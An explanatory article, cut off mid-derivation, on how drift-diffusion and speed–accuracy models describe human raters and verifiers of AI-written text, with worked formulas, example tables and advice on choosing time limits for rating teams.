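# Speed–accuracy trade-off models applied to people who rate and verify AI-written text

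## How a rater trades speed for accuracy, and the drift-diffusion model of that choice

The speed–accuracy trade-off is the loss of accuracy that comes with deciding sooner on the same task. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly in laboratory tasks such as judging which of two lines is longer or which way a field of dots is moving. Since 1960 they have described it with sequential-sampling models, also called evidence-accumulation models, in which a person adds up noisy evidence over time and answers once they have enough. The best known of these, the drift-diffusion model, covers choices between two options. People who judge AI-written text face the same trade-off, since they usually decide for themselves when they have read enough.

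### The rating job

A rater is a person who says which of two AI answers is better, or who scores a single answer. In a comparison task, each item shows the rater a prompt with two AI answers side by side. The rater reads for as long as they like, picks one answer and goes on to the next item. The response time runs from when the item appears to when the rater picks. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score AI answers. They then adjust the language model to make it more likely to produce high-scoring answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes this step. Raters who stop reading too soon therefore affect more than their own batch, because the reward model learns from their mistakes.

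A verifier checks whether an AI answer is correct or contains an error. Like a rater, a verifier chooses between two verdicts and must decide when to stop checking.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a recent example of such rating, in a study of how people want a language model to use what it remembers. Participants saw a query with two responses side by side and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. The researchers dropped 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour, which left 821 judgments from 87 people. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

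The 68% agreement rate allows a rough estimate of how often raters err. Suppose a rater picks the answer they would choose after a full and careful reading with probability p on any one occasion. Two independent judgments of the same pair then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds to p = 0.80, and about one pick in five would go against the rater's own settled view. This estimate deserves little weight because it rests on ten people, treats all pairs as equally hard and ignores the "about the same" option. It does suggest that errors are common enough to be worth explaining, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish errors caused by stopping early from those caused by two nearly equal answers.

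Under this calculation, a rater's pick is accurate if it matches the answer the same rater would favour with unlimited reading. Accuracy for a rater is therefore a kind of consistency, whereas a verifier's verdict is right or wrong in the ordinary sense.

*Time-varying decision boundaries* separates any such judgment into a stopping problem (how much information to take in before answering) and a decision problem (which answer to give). Instructions to raters deal almost entirely with the decision problem. The models treat both together, and began with the stopping problem.

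### From Wald's test to the diffusion model

Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first demonstration of the tradeoff in choices to 1911, when Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer or shorter. Henmon sorted the answers by how long each had taken and found that accuracy varied with time in an orderly way. Garrett soon replicated the finding in a dissertation that named the relation, but few people studied it for nearly three decades afterward.

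The idea came from statistics, where Alan Turing and Abraham Wald independently asked how to decide between two hypotheses when each further observation takes time and effort. An inspector who tests a fixed number of items from a batch of goods wastes work whenever the first few are enough to decide whether to accept or reject it. Under Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the inspector updates the odds after each observation and stops as soon as they pass an upper or lower limit.

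In a 1958 experiment by Becker, participants saw lettered cards one at a time and had to say whether the cards came from a source with two Ps for every Q or from one with equal numbers. They could look at as many cards as they wanted. A P is 4/3 times as likely to come from the two-to-one source as from the even one, and a Q is 2/3 times as likely, so each P multiplies the odds in favor of the two-to-one source by 4/3 and each Q by 2/3. Someone who starts from even odds and wants 9-to-1 odds for either answer can stop after eight Ps or six Qs in a row, but will need many more cards if the letters are mixed. Someone who wants 99 to 1 needs sixteen Ps in a row. The odds a person requires determine both how often they will be wrong and how long they will take. Becker's participants behaved roughly as Wald's procedure prescribes.

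In 1960 Stone combined Wald's mathematics with the assumption that the senses deliver a stream of noisy samples, which people add up. In his model, a random walk, the running total steps up or down with each sample until it reaches the threshold for one answer or the other. High thresholds give the noise time to average out, while low ones lead to quick answers that are often wrong because the total reaches the wrong threshold by chance.

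Ollman proposed instead that people mix two kinds of response, instant guesses and slow controlled decisions, and that hurrying only raises the share of guesses. Yellott found support for this in a simple colour task. Swensson then used a harder discrimination task, separated out the responses that looked like guesses, and found that the accuracy of the rest still varied with response time. The guessing account also implies that errors are always faster than correct answers, but often they are not. Heitz concludes that a mixture of guesses and decisions cannot fully explain the trade-off. It is still a plausible part of the explanation for paid rating work, where a batch may well contain both real decisions and guesses.

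Stone's model predicts that when both thresholds are equally far from the starting point, wrong answers take the same time on average as right ones, which data almost always contradict. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) describes two later changes that address this. Laming (1968) let the starting point vary from trial to trial, which can make errors faster than correct answers. Ratcliff (1978) let the quality of the evidence vary between trials, which can make errors slower. Ratcliff's continuous-time version became the standard drift-diffusion model, and later work showed that with both kinds of variation it reproduces fast errors, slow errors and a switch from one to the other within a single experiment.

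### The model step by step

Most of what follows needs only the simple form of the model, which has no variation between trials. This form uses one number, x, the net evidence for answer A over answer B. A rater with no prior leaning starts at x = 0. Reading a hard point that A gets right raises x, and reading an invented reference in A lowers it. The rater picks A when x reaches +b and B when x reaches −b.

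Up to that moment, the evidence follows

x(t) = v·t + W(t),

where t is time and W(t) is Brownian motion, the continuous version of adding up many small coin tosses. In a short interval dt, x changes by v·dt plus a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation √dt.

The **drift rate, v**, is the average speed and direction of the evidence. It is positive when the evidence favours A and negative when it favours B, and its magnitude is large when the rater is able or the item is easy. Suppose time is in minutes and v = 1. After one second, the drift has contributed about 0.017 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the rater learns almost nothing from a one-second glance. After one minute both equal 1, and after four minutes the drift has contributed 4 while the noise has a standard deviation of only 2. If v is 0.25, the drift takes sixteen minutes to equal the standard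 deviation of the noise.

The **boundary**, b, is the net evidence the rater requires before deciding, and is the model's measure of caution. The standard model holds it constant while the rater works on an item, though some researchers think it falls as time passes.

**Starting point.** A rater may lean towards one answer before reading either. Ratcliff and McKoon describe people whose starting point moves towards the response that has been correct more often. By analogy, a rater who has learned to expect the longer answer to win would start above 0 whenever A is longer. When the two answers are exactly tied, a rater who starts one-fifth of the way from 0 to +b picks A 60% of the time.

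A bias can also affect the drift rate, as when the rater finds every sentence of the longer answer slightly more impressive than it deserves. A higher boundary reduces the effect of a head start of fixed size, because the rater collects more evidence on top of it. But it makes a bias in the drift worse, because the rater accumulates more of the biased evidence. Telling raters to take more care would therefore help only with the head start.

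Response time includes **non-decision time**, which is time spent on anything other than weighing evidence. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) puts it at 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in typical laboratory tasks, where it consists of perceiving the display and pressing a key. A rater also has to scroll, and perhaps write a note, so non-decision time could be far longer. It is not obvious whether a first read-through counts as weighing evidence or comes before it. This matters because, in the model, caution changes only the time spent weighing evidence.

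**Noise.** Evidence has no natural unit, so doubling the drift, the boundary and the noise together leaves every prediction unchanged. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) explain in *Diffusion Decision Model* that modellers therefore have to fix one quantity and usually choose the noise. Here it is 1, with time in minutes. Published values of v and b depend on both the noise and the time unit. A rater with v = 1 and b = 1 in minutes has v = 0.13 and b = 7.7 in seconds if the noise is still 1. Ratcliff and McKoon place the boundaries at 0 and a instead of −b and +b, so their a is twice the b used here.

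Ratcliff and McKoon tested whether these parameters measure what their names suggest, using people who judged the direction of moving dots. Changes in difficulty altered the quality of the evidence, instructions to be fast or accurate altered the boundaries, and changes in how often each direction occurred biased the starting point and drift. The parameters separate these effects well but not perfectly. Ratcliff and colleagues note that instructions that put extreme stress on speed can also lower the drift rate, and Heitz lists several studies that reject the boundary as the only source of the trade-off. Treating b as caution is a sound approximation within such tasks, but it is likely to fail first when raters are hurried very hard.

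### Two formulas and an example in minutes

With the start at 0 and the noise at 1, the model gives both halves of the trade-off in closed form. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) states them together, in slightly different letters:

Probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

Mean decision time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

In both formulas, v is the size of the drift, which points towards the boundary for the correct answer. As its input increases from 0, tanh rises from 0 towards 1, reaching 0.96 at an input of 2. When v is zero, the mean time is b² and the rater is equally likely to pick either answer.

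The formula for mean decision time comes from writing the average final value of x in two ways. At the moment of decision x is either +b or −b, so its average is b times the difference between the probabilities of being right and wrong, or b tanh(bv). The drift adds v per minute and the noise averages to zero, so the average final value is also v times the mean decision time. Setting the two equal and dividing by v gives a mean decision time of (b/v) tanh(bv). With v = 1 and b = 1, a rater is right 88% of the time and wrong 12%, so the average final value is 0.76 and the mean decision time is 0.76 minutes.

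The accuracy formula follows from the fact that the average of exp(−2vx) stays constant as the evidence accumulates. This average is 1 at the start, where x = 0. At the end it is p·exp(−2bv) + (1 − p)·exp(2bv), where p is the probability of being correct. Setting that equal to 1 and solving for p gives the formula.

The table below applies both formulas to a clear item, a close item and an exact tie. The drift rates are round numbers for illustration, not estimates from real raters, and the times exclude non-decision time.

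| Boundary | Clear item (v = 1) | Close item (v = 0.25) | Tie (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 73% in 0.23 min | 56% in 0.25 min | 50% in 0.25 min |
| b = 1 | 88% in 0.76 min | 62% in 0.98 min | 50% in 1.00 min |
| b = 2 | 98% in 1.93 min | 73% in 3.70 min | 50% in 4.00 min |
| b = 4 | over 99.9% in 4.00 min | 88% in 12.2 min | 50% in 16.0 min |

If a rater doubles the boundary from 1 to 2, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points on the clear item, for an extra 1.17 minutes, and by 11 points on the close item, for an extra 2.72 minutes. The gains are about the same, but each point takes more than twice as long on the close item. The rater also removes a much smaller share of the errors there. Errors fall from 38 in 100 to 27 on the close item, compared with 12 in 100 to 2 on the clear item.

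The pattern arises because the odds of a correct pick are exp(2bv) to 1, so doubling the boundary squares them. On the clear item, this raises the odds from 7.4 to 55. On the close item, it raises them only from 1.6 to 2.7, because squaring a number that near to 1 changes it little. The rater reaches 88% accuracy on the clear item in 0.76 minutes, but needs b = 4 and 12.2 minutes to reach it on the close item. In general, reaching the same accuracy with a quarter of the drift takes sixteen times as long.

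The column for ties is perhaps the most troubling for someone running a rating job, because a rater with a constant boundary spends the most time on the pairs where time helps least. A careful rater with b = 2 spends four minutes on average comparing two equally good answers. The model has no "about the same" option, so it predicts a long deliberation and then an arbitrary pick. An interface that offers that option, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, lets raters report a tie instead, but the two-boundary model then no longer describes the task exactly.

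If half the pairs in a batch are clear and half are close, moving from b = 1 to b = 2 raises average accuracy from 75% to 86% and average decision time from 0.87 to 2.81 minutes. The rater then makes less than a third as many picks per hour. Whether the added accuracy is worth having fewer picks depends on how the picks will be used, which the formulas don't include.

These are averages, and single decisions vary widely around them. With v = 1 and b = 1, the decision time has a mean of 0.76 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.58. Its distribution has a long right tail because decision times have a minimum but no maximum. A single very quick or very slow pick is therefore weak evidence about a rater.

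### What is left when nobody records the time

Most reward-model training keeps the pick and ignores how long it took. The standard formula for that purpose is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and turns the difference into a probability:

Probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The Bradley–Terry model has the same form as the accuracy formula, with the score difference r_A − r_B in place of 2bv. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) makes this connection for reward learning, where the diffusion model reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry if drift equals the difference in reward between two options and response times are ignored. Economists call the same formula the logit model of choice, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) gives this reduction as a reason for economists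 to be particularly interested in the diffusion model.

The equivalence makes the diffusion model easy to adopt, since the model keeps the usual treatment of the picks and adds a prediction about time. Picks depend on b and v only through their product, so picks alone can't separate the two. A rater with v = 1 and b = 1 and a rater with v = 0.5 and b = 2 are both right 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.76 minutes on average and the second takes 3.05. A Bradley–Terry score difference therefore mixes how much better one answer seemed with how cautious the rater was. If two raters see equally strong evidence and one has twice the boundary, fitting each rater separately will put the two answers twice as far apart for the more cautious one.

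Developers who pool many raters into one reward model in effect assume that differences in the raters' boundaries do not matter. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Their raters differ in drift but share a single boundary, which they equate with a common "temperature" (the scale of the scores) in Bradley–Terry. They also report that standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, although doing so would need little extra instrumentation. Without those times, nobody can check from anonymous raters' picks whether the raters share a boundary.

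### Related models, and the tasks behind the evidence

Some models related to the diffusion model treat the evidence differently. In racing-accumulator models, each option accumulates its own total of evidence, and the first to reach a common threshold wins. These models extend easily to three or more options, and Brown and Heathcote's version, in *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (2008), omits the moment-to-moment noise. In decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, a person's attention moves among the options' attributes or possible outcomes, so preference shifts until one option passes a threshold.

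Decision field theory seems to describe a rater who shifts attention back and forth between factual accuracy and tone better than a diffusion model with a single steady drift does. But the diffusion model has simpler formulas and a closer link to Bradley–Terry. In one comparison, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan found that it also predicted choices between rewards received at different times better than a racing model did.

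The drift-diffusion model has a strong record in psychology. Boag et al. (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, credit evidence-accumulation models with explaining the speed–accuracy trade-off, the different speeds of correct and incorrect responses, and the skew of response times. But that record comes from quick decisions. The meta-analysis *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists the three most common kinds of task: deciding whether an item appeared earlier, telling two stimuli apart, and judging whether a string of letters is a word.

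The model's main developers intend it for fast decisions. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict it to single-stage decisions with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds, which excludes reasoning, for example. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, say it may work somewhat beyond one second, but they expect much longer decisions to involve several attempts. Ratcliff and colleagues class choices such as which car to buy separately, as prolonged deliberation. A rater who spends three minutes on two long answers is well outside all of these limits.

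Another difference is how well researchers can measure the stimulus. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan point out that the drift-diffusion model was developed with stimuli whose strength researchers could measure. In a moving-dots experiment, for example, the experimenter knows what share of the dots move together and can check whether the drift rate changes with it. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much better one AI answer is than another. Researchers studying rating work therefore have to estimate the drift rate from the same choices and response times that the model is supposed to explain, which makes a wrong model harder to detect.

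Work on reward models has adopted the diffusion model anyway. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, assumes that a person comparing two responses to a prompt follows a diffusion process. It sets the boundaries at ±½, which makes the drift equal to the Bradley–Terry score difference. This assumption is convenient for deriving an estimator, but it isn't evidence that people read this way. The 2026 study by Echenique, Fallah and colleagues tests its method on simulated data and on choices between rewards at different times, neither of which involves long text. Applying the model to long reading requires separate evidence from raters' recorded picks and reading times.

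## Measuring how accuracy grows with time: deadlines and signals to respond

A team that wants to know whether its raters should read for longer needs the speed–accuracy function, which plots accuracy against the processing time allowed. Sorting answers into quick, medium and slow groups by logged response time and comparing their accuracy doesn't produce this curve, because raters choose their own times and take longer over hard items. They also make more errors on those items, so the slow group would contain more of the errors, and the plot would suggest that longer reading makes raters less accurate.

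Even when items are equally difficult, plotting accuracy against response time doesn't show how extra time affects accuracy. In the simple diffusion model, a rater with a fixed boundary is as accurate on slow answers to an item as on quick ones, so the plot is flat even though a higher boundary would raise accuracy. Heitz simulated an experiment with three deadlines, at which accuracy was 50%, 70% and 90%. Within a single deadline, accuracy could rise, fall or stay level with response time, depending on whether errors were slightly faster or slower than correct answers. Measuring the effect of extra time therefore requires someone other than the rater to set the response time.

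### Ways of setting the time

Telling people to be quick or careful is the simplest method and the least precise. Heitz doubts that people can maintain more than about three distinct levels of emphasis, and notes that they tend to return towards their own pace. Two people told to hurry may also speed up by different amounts.

A response deadline sets a specific time limit, such as four minutes. Raters still decide when they have enough evidence, but they know the limit and can lower their decision boundary to meet it. Deadlines therefore measure how accurate raters are when they have planned for the limit.

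In the signal-to-respond method, a tone sounds at a moment the person cannot predict, and they must answer at once. Reed introduced it in 1973 to test the theory that hurried people simply guess more often. His participants had to wait for the signal, so they could not guess early, yet their accuracy still varied with time. Because people cannot plan for the signal, they should begin every item in the same way, and the method measures how much they have worked out when the signal sounds. It works less well at long delays, when some people have already decided and are only waiting. Meyer and colleagues dealt with this by letting people answer whenever they liked and interrupting them on only some trials.

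Limited exposure controls how long people can read by removing the text after a set time. It doesn't control how long they can think, because their answers are untimed. They also have to judge from memory.

Heitz describes one direct comparison by Dambacher and Hübner, who gave the same people the same task with deadlines and with signals to respond. The two speed–accuracy curves agreed surprisingly well, though performance was somewhat lower with signals. The laboratory task was quick, however, and people reading for several minutes have much more room to plan around a deadline.

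### The curve and its three numbers

Researchers usually plot accuracy as d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, separately from any general leaning towards one response. For a verifier, d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms). Hits are the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, false alarms are the share of faulty answers accepted, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A verifier who accepts 84% of correct answers and 16% of faulty ones has a d′ of about 2. One who accepts correct and faulty answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

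Wickelgren, Dosher and others who used these methods in the 1970s found that accuracy typically stays at chance for a while, climbs quickly and then levels off. The usual formula for this shape, which Logačev and Bozkurt (2021), in *Statistical Power in Response Signal Paradigm Experiments*, credit to Dosher, is

d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that.

The ceiling, λ, is the accuracy a person would reach with unlimited time. The starting delay, δ, is the time before accuracy rises above chance. The rate, β, determines how quickly accuracy approaches the ceiling after that, and 1/β is the time needed to cover about 63% of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

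Suppose a hypothetical rater has λ = 2, β = 0.5 per minute and δ = 1 minute. For the first minute, the rater is still reading the prompt and the openings of the answers, and can only guess. At two minutes, d′ is 2(1 − exp(−0.5)), or 0.79. If the rater is choosing between a better and a worse answer, the probability of a correct choice is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The divisor is √2 because the rater's impressions of both answers are noisy. For a verifier who sees one answer and has no bias toward either verdict, the probability is Φ(d′/2).

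| Minutes allowed | d′ | Right when choosing between two answers | Right when checking one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 71.1% | 65.3% |
| 4 | 1.55 | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| 8 | 1.94 | 91.5% | 83.4% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 92.1% | 84.1% |

Two groups can differ in one of these numbers and not in the others. In a study by Heitz and Engle, people with high and low working memory capacity had to name a letter surrounded by conflicting letters, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups' accuracy started at chance and appeared to reach the same ceiling, but it rose more slowly in the low-capacity group. With a single deadline, the study could have found a large difference or none, depending on the deadline chosen.

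In the simple diffusion model, accuracy approaches 100% with time for any drift rate v above zero. If a rater gathers evidence until a signal arrives at time t, the probability of a correct pick is Φ(v√t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy levels off below 100% if the drift rate varies enough between items that the evidence in some of them favors the wrong pick, however long the rater reads. Accuracy may also stop rising once a rater has read everything and checked what they can, since more time would bring no new evidence.

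### Choosing a limit from the curve

For the invented rater, going from two minutes to four raises accuracy in the two-answer choice by 15 percentage points, and going from four to eight raises it by only 5 more. Whether those 5 points justify four more minutes depends on what else the team could do with the time. Suppose the team has twelve minutes of reading time per item. One rater who reads for all twelve is right 92% of the time. Six raters who read for two minutes each and vote, breaking ties at random, are right 85% of the time. Three raters who read for four minutes each and vote are right 95% of the time.

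If n raters err independently, averaging their impressions multiplies d′ by √n, so the best time limit is the one that maximizes d′(t)²/t. In this example, that limit is about 4.4 minutes, and any limit between four and five minutes is almost as good. If loading and submitting an item takes noticeable time, the denominator should include that time too.

The rule depends heavily on raters making independent errors, which is doubtful for AI-written text. A fluent false claim may mislead all three raters in the same way, and then a vote won't correct the mistake. Where shared errors are common and raters would catch them with more time, the time limit should be longer than the rule gives.

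### Curves for sentence comprehension

The most detailed curves for tasks like reading come from single sentences. McElree, Foraker and Dyer (2003), in *Memory structures that subserve sentence comprehension*, used signals to respond in three experiments that varied the distance between related words. In "The book ripped", the verb directly follows its subject. In "The book that the editor admired ripped", a reader has to connect "ripped" to "book" across four words, and a still longer version separates them by eight. Accuracy fell as the distance grew, but the amount of intervening material did not affect processing speed.

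Johns, Matsuki and Van Dyke (2015), in *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, repeated part of this work with spoken sentences. Five Yale undergraduates each judged whether 384 sentences were acceptable English. They pressed a key in time with 15 tones, 350 milliseconds apart, and switched answers whenever they changed their mind. By the last few tones, d′ was 3.58 for the shortest sentences, 2.55 for the middle ones and 1.45 for the longest. For a judge who favors neither answer, that is about 96%, 90% and 77% correct. In the best-fitting model, accuracy rose at the same rate for all three lengths, but it began to rise at 0.83 seconds when the verb directly followed its subject and at 1.22 seconds for both kinds of longer sentence.

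If the same held for rating, a longer time limit would not prevent some errors. A rater whose accuracy is still rising quickly would gain from another minute, but one who has lost track of how two distant passages relate may already be at the ceiling. However, the students in this experiment could not reread a sentence, whereas a rater can scroll up and reread a passage. Rereading might raise the ceiling but make accuracy rise more slowly, and we cannot tell from these experiments whether it does.

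The method can also detect differences in speed. Readers often slow down at ambiguous sentences, but researchers cannot tell from response times alone whether readers need longer to reach an interpretation or end up with a poorer one. Martin and McElree (2018), in *Retrieval cues and syntactic ambiguity resolution*, found that ambiguous sentences took 250 milliseconds longer to interpret than unambiguous ones. Accuracy rose for both kinds when the verb was a better fit for the true subject.

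Experiments can easily miss differences in speed, so finding none is weaker evidence than it looks. Logačev and Bozkurt simulated experiments with 10 to 50 participants, using values typical of sentence studies. When each participant gave one response per trial, the simulated experiments reliably detected differences of more than 0.6 in the ceiling at every sample size except the smallest. They detected differences in the starting delay less than half the time at many sample sizes, and differences in the rate even less often. Power to detect differences in speed was especially poor when participants gave several responses per trial, as in the study by Johns and colleagues. The effect of distance on the ceiling is therefore well supported, but whether distance affects speed remains open.

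### News items under a time limit

Judging whether a news headline is true is closer to a verifier's work, though the text is still very short. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, showed 760 American participants 16 true and 16 false headlines, laid out as Facebook posts. About half the participants had no time limit. The others saw a six-second countdown and lost the five-pence bonus for any headline they judged too late. The researchers chose six seconds because the median response time in an untimed pilot study was 6.9 seconds.

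Participants with no time limit judged 72.7% of headlines correctly, while those with a limit judged 69.6% correctly. Estimated discrimination (the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, on the same scale as d′) was 1.44 without the limit and 1.17 with it. Participants with the limit were less accurate on both true and false headlines. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and the limit made no clear difference to this (a change of 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.13).

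The six-second limit lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, but it was a mild limit, since nearly half of the untimed judgments in the pilot already took less than six seconds. The result is therefore not evidence that time pressure in general reduces accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was still rising around six seconds, but two conditions are too few to estimate its ceiling, rate and delay separately, so the study doesn't show how much further it would have risen.

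An earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues found a larger difference between false and true headlines. Participants judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a second mental task, and could then revise their answers with no time limit. Revision improved accuracy mainly because participants believed fewer false headlines, and it did little for true ones. Because the first judgments combined a deadline with a distraction, the experiment does not separate the effect of extra time from the effect of removing the distraction.

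*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, February 2026) reports a study that limited exposure time instead of response time. For two weeks, 110 students at the University of Konstanz received three news items a day on their phones, each a headline with up to three sentences of text. Some items were originals, some were AI paraphrases, and some contained false information that GPT-4 had written into them. The item either disappeared after seven seconds or stayed on the screen beside the questions, at random. Participants could take as long as they wanted to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

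Over 4,189 usable trials, the seven-second display raised the ratings of false items by 0.22 points and left those of true items about the same. The gap in ratings between true and false items shrank by a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Unlimited time to think evidently did not make up for the short display. But participants in the unlimited condition could look back at the text while they answered, so part of the difference may come from having to judge from memory after the short display. A rating team could isolate reading time by hiding the text before the question in every condition.

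### Very brief displays in 2016

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) tested an extreme time limit in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*. They showed paid workers a stream of images for 100 milliseconds each and asked them to press the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. They told the workers to expect mistakes. On average, the workers pressed the key about 378 milliseconds late, when several more images had already gone past. Each worker saw the images in a different order, and the researchers used a statistical model of the delay to find which image each key press most likely referred to.

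Five workers at this speed were as precise as three workers going at their own pace. In both groups, 97% of the images labelled positive were positive. The five faster workers found 81% of the positive images, compared with 96% for the other three, but used 0.5 seconds of labour per image instead of 5.1. With the same method, two workers who saw 105-word articles for two seconds each identified those on a given topic with 95% precision, but missed 19% of them.

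The method failed when workers had to notice that something was missing. Asked to press the key when an image did not contain a dog, they caught only 31% of such images, and the researchers had to slow the stream to 500 milliseconds to raise this to 90%. Ruling out a dog requires looking over the whole picture, while a glance can be enough to find one. A verifier who certifies that an answer contains no error must likewise check all of it, so many quick looks are a poor substitute for a full reading.

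### A procedure for a rating team

The team first needs items with known answers, such as pairs in which one answer contains a planted error, or questions with a solution that anyone can check. The items should be about as long and difficult as the real work. They should include enough easy and hard ones to fit a separate curve to each, because a curve fitted only to obvious errors would make short time limits look safer than they are.

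Next, a small untimed pilot shows how long raters normally take. Heitz advises choosing limits that go somewhat beyond this range at both ends. Three limits are the minimum for describing the curve, and experiments often use five to eight. If the pilot median is three minutes, limits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 minutes would be reasonable. A computer should assign the limits at random, so that each item appears under every limit and no rater sees an item twice.

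The number of judgments needed depends on which part of the curve matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 71% and 86% accuracy, the team needs about 110 judgments at each time limit. For the difference between 86% and 91.5%, it needs nearly 600. Collecting 400 judgments at each of five limits takes about 127 hours of reading and gives every point on the curve a margin of error of 3 to 5 percentage points. These figures assume that all judgments are independent, so they are too low when a few raters or items supply most of the data.

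Researchers who study sentence comprehension can fit a curve to each person, which avoids the distortion from averaging people with different delays. But the smallest design that Logačev and Bozkurt simulated has 1,360 judgments per participant, which would take a rater about 91 hours at four minutes each. A rating team will therefore have to pool data from its raters, preferably with a model that estimates the average curve and the differences between raters together. Asking for a provisional pick every minute would give several points from one reading, but successive picks by the same rater are not independent, and the interruptions may change how the rater reads.

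Guessing at the deadline can distort the curve at the shortest time limits. Under a one-minute limit, many raters will answer before reaching the relevant passage, so the team should ask them after each item whether they had finished reading. It should also keep every item in the analysis and count a missing answer as half right in a two-way choice. Sultan and colleagues could safely drop late answers because these made up only 2% of trials. With long texts, late answers may be common and mostly on hard items, and dropping them would overstate accuracy at the shortest limits.

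Raters also adapt to a limit they know about, for instance by skimming from the start. To measure how accuracy grows during normal reading, the team should keep the limits hidden, vary them unpredictably and ask for an answer when the signal comes. To learn how raters will perform under an announced four-minute limit, it should announce the limit, allow some practice, keep the limit the same throughout each block of items and randomize the order of the blocks. Results from one design may not apply to the other.

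Once the job is running, a rating team can check whether the time limit still suits it by mixing items with known answers into the normal work. In the laboratory, Rinkenauer and colleagues lengthened or shortened deadlines after each block to hold accuracy near a target. A rating team would need larger blocks and slower adjustments, because with 50 known items and a true accuracy of 86%, chance alone can move measured accuracy by almost 10 percentage points in either direction.

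## Telling a rater's ability from a rater's caution

The two raters from the earlier example, whom we'll call Ana and Ben, are both right 88% of the time, so we can distinguish them only by their response times. Ana has a drift rate of 1 and a boundary of 1, and decides in 0.76 minutes on average. Ben has a drift rate of 0.5 and a boundary of 2, and takes 3.05 minutes on average.

A manager should treat Ana and Ben differently. Ana gathers evidence quickly and stops early, so she should read for longer. If she doubles her boundary, the model predicts 98% accuracy in 1.93 minutes, which is still less time than Ben takes now. Ben is already careful, and to reach 98% he would have to raise his boundary to 4 and take 7.7 minutes per decision. He would gain more from training, clearer guidelines or items on a subject he knows, since any of these could raise his drift rate. Telling Ben to hurry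 would probably be a mistake, because his accuracy would fall to 71% if he lowered his boundary enough to match Ana's current pace.

The manager can't observe drift rates or boundaries, so she has to estimate them from picks and response times. She also has to allow for non-decision time, since a rater may be slow only because pages load slowly.

### Collecting and cleaning the data

The minimum record for each item is the rater, the item, the instructions in force, the rater's choice and the response time. Each response time should cover one decision and one answer. A form that requires five separate scores before the rater can submit records one time for five decisions, which the model doesn't describe.

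The items must be hard enough to produce errors. Boag et al. recommend error rates between 5% and 35%, and treat ten errors as the bare minimum for identifying the model. Ana and Ben, who are wrong 12% of the time, would each make about 24 errors in 200 items.

The standard model also assumes that a rater's drift rate and boundary stay the same throughout the batch. But drift rates rise as people learn a task, and boundaries may fall as people grow impatient to finish. A team should therefore leave out practice items, compare raters over the same stretch of work, and check whether each rater's response times change between blocks of items. Boag et al. advise against telling people after each item whether they were right, because this can change how they respond to the next one. They suggest a summary after each block instead.

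Some response times have little to do with weighing evidence. Very fast answers may be guesses. To remove them, Boag et al. prefer to sort the answers from fastest to slowest, find the time at which accuracy rises above chance, and discard everything faster. Very slow answers may include a phone call or a coffee break. One common rule discards any time more than three standard deviations above the rater's mean, using a version of the standard deviation that a few extreme values can't inflate. But Boag et al. warn that many slow answers are real decisions. It is safer to have raters press a button to open each item, so that breaks fall between items, and to log when they switch to another window.

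The team also has to decide what the two boundaries represent. They can stand for "right" and "wrong", but this requires known answers and works best when raters don't lean towards either option. They can also stand for the options themselves, such as "A" and "B", or "correct" and "contains an error" for a verifier. Boag et al. recommend coding by option, which can reveal, for example, a verifier who starts close to "correct" and so accepts sound answers quickly but takes longer to reject faulty ones. Coding by correctness would mix these fast and slow responses.

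### The EZ-diffusion equations

*An EZ-diffusion model for response time and accuracy* (Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Grasman, 2007) introduced a shortcut that needs only the proportion correct (P), the mean response time (M) and the variance of response times (V). It codes each pick as correct or incorrect and uses the simple diffusion model, which assumes that the rater has no prior leaning, all items are equally hard and non-decision time is constant.

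P gives the product of boundary and drift rate. Turning the accuracy formula around gives

L = ln(P / (1 − P)) = 2bv.

A second equation has to separate b from v. Mean response time can't provide it alone, because it includes an unknown amount of non-decision time. The variance can, because a constant non-decision time delays every answer equally and leaves the variance unchanged. In the simple model,

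V = (b/v³) · [tanh(bv) − bv(1 − tanh²(bv))].

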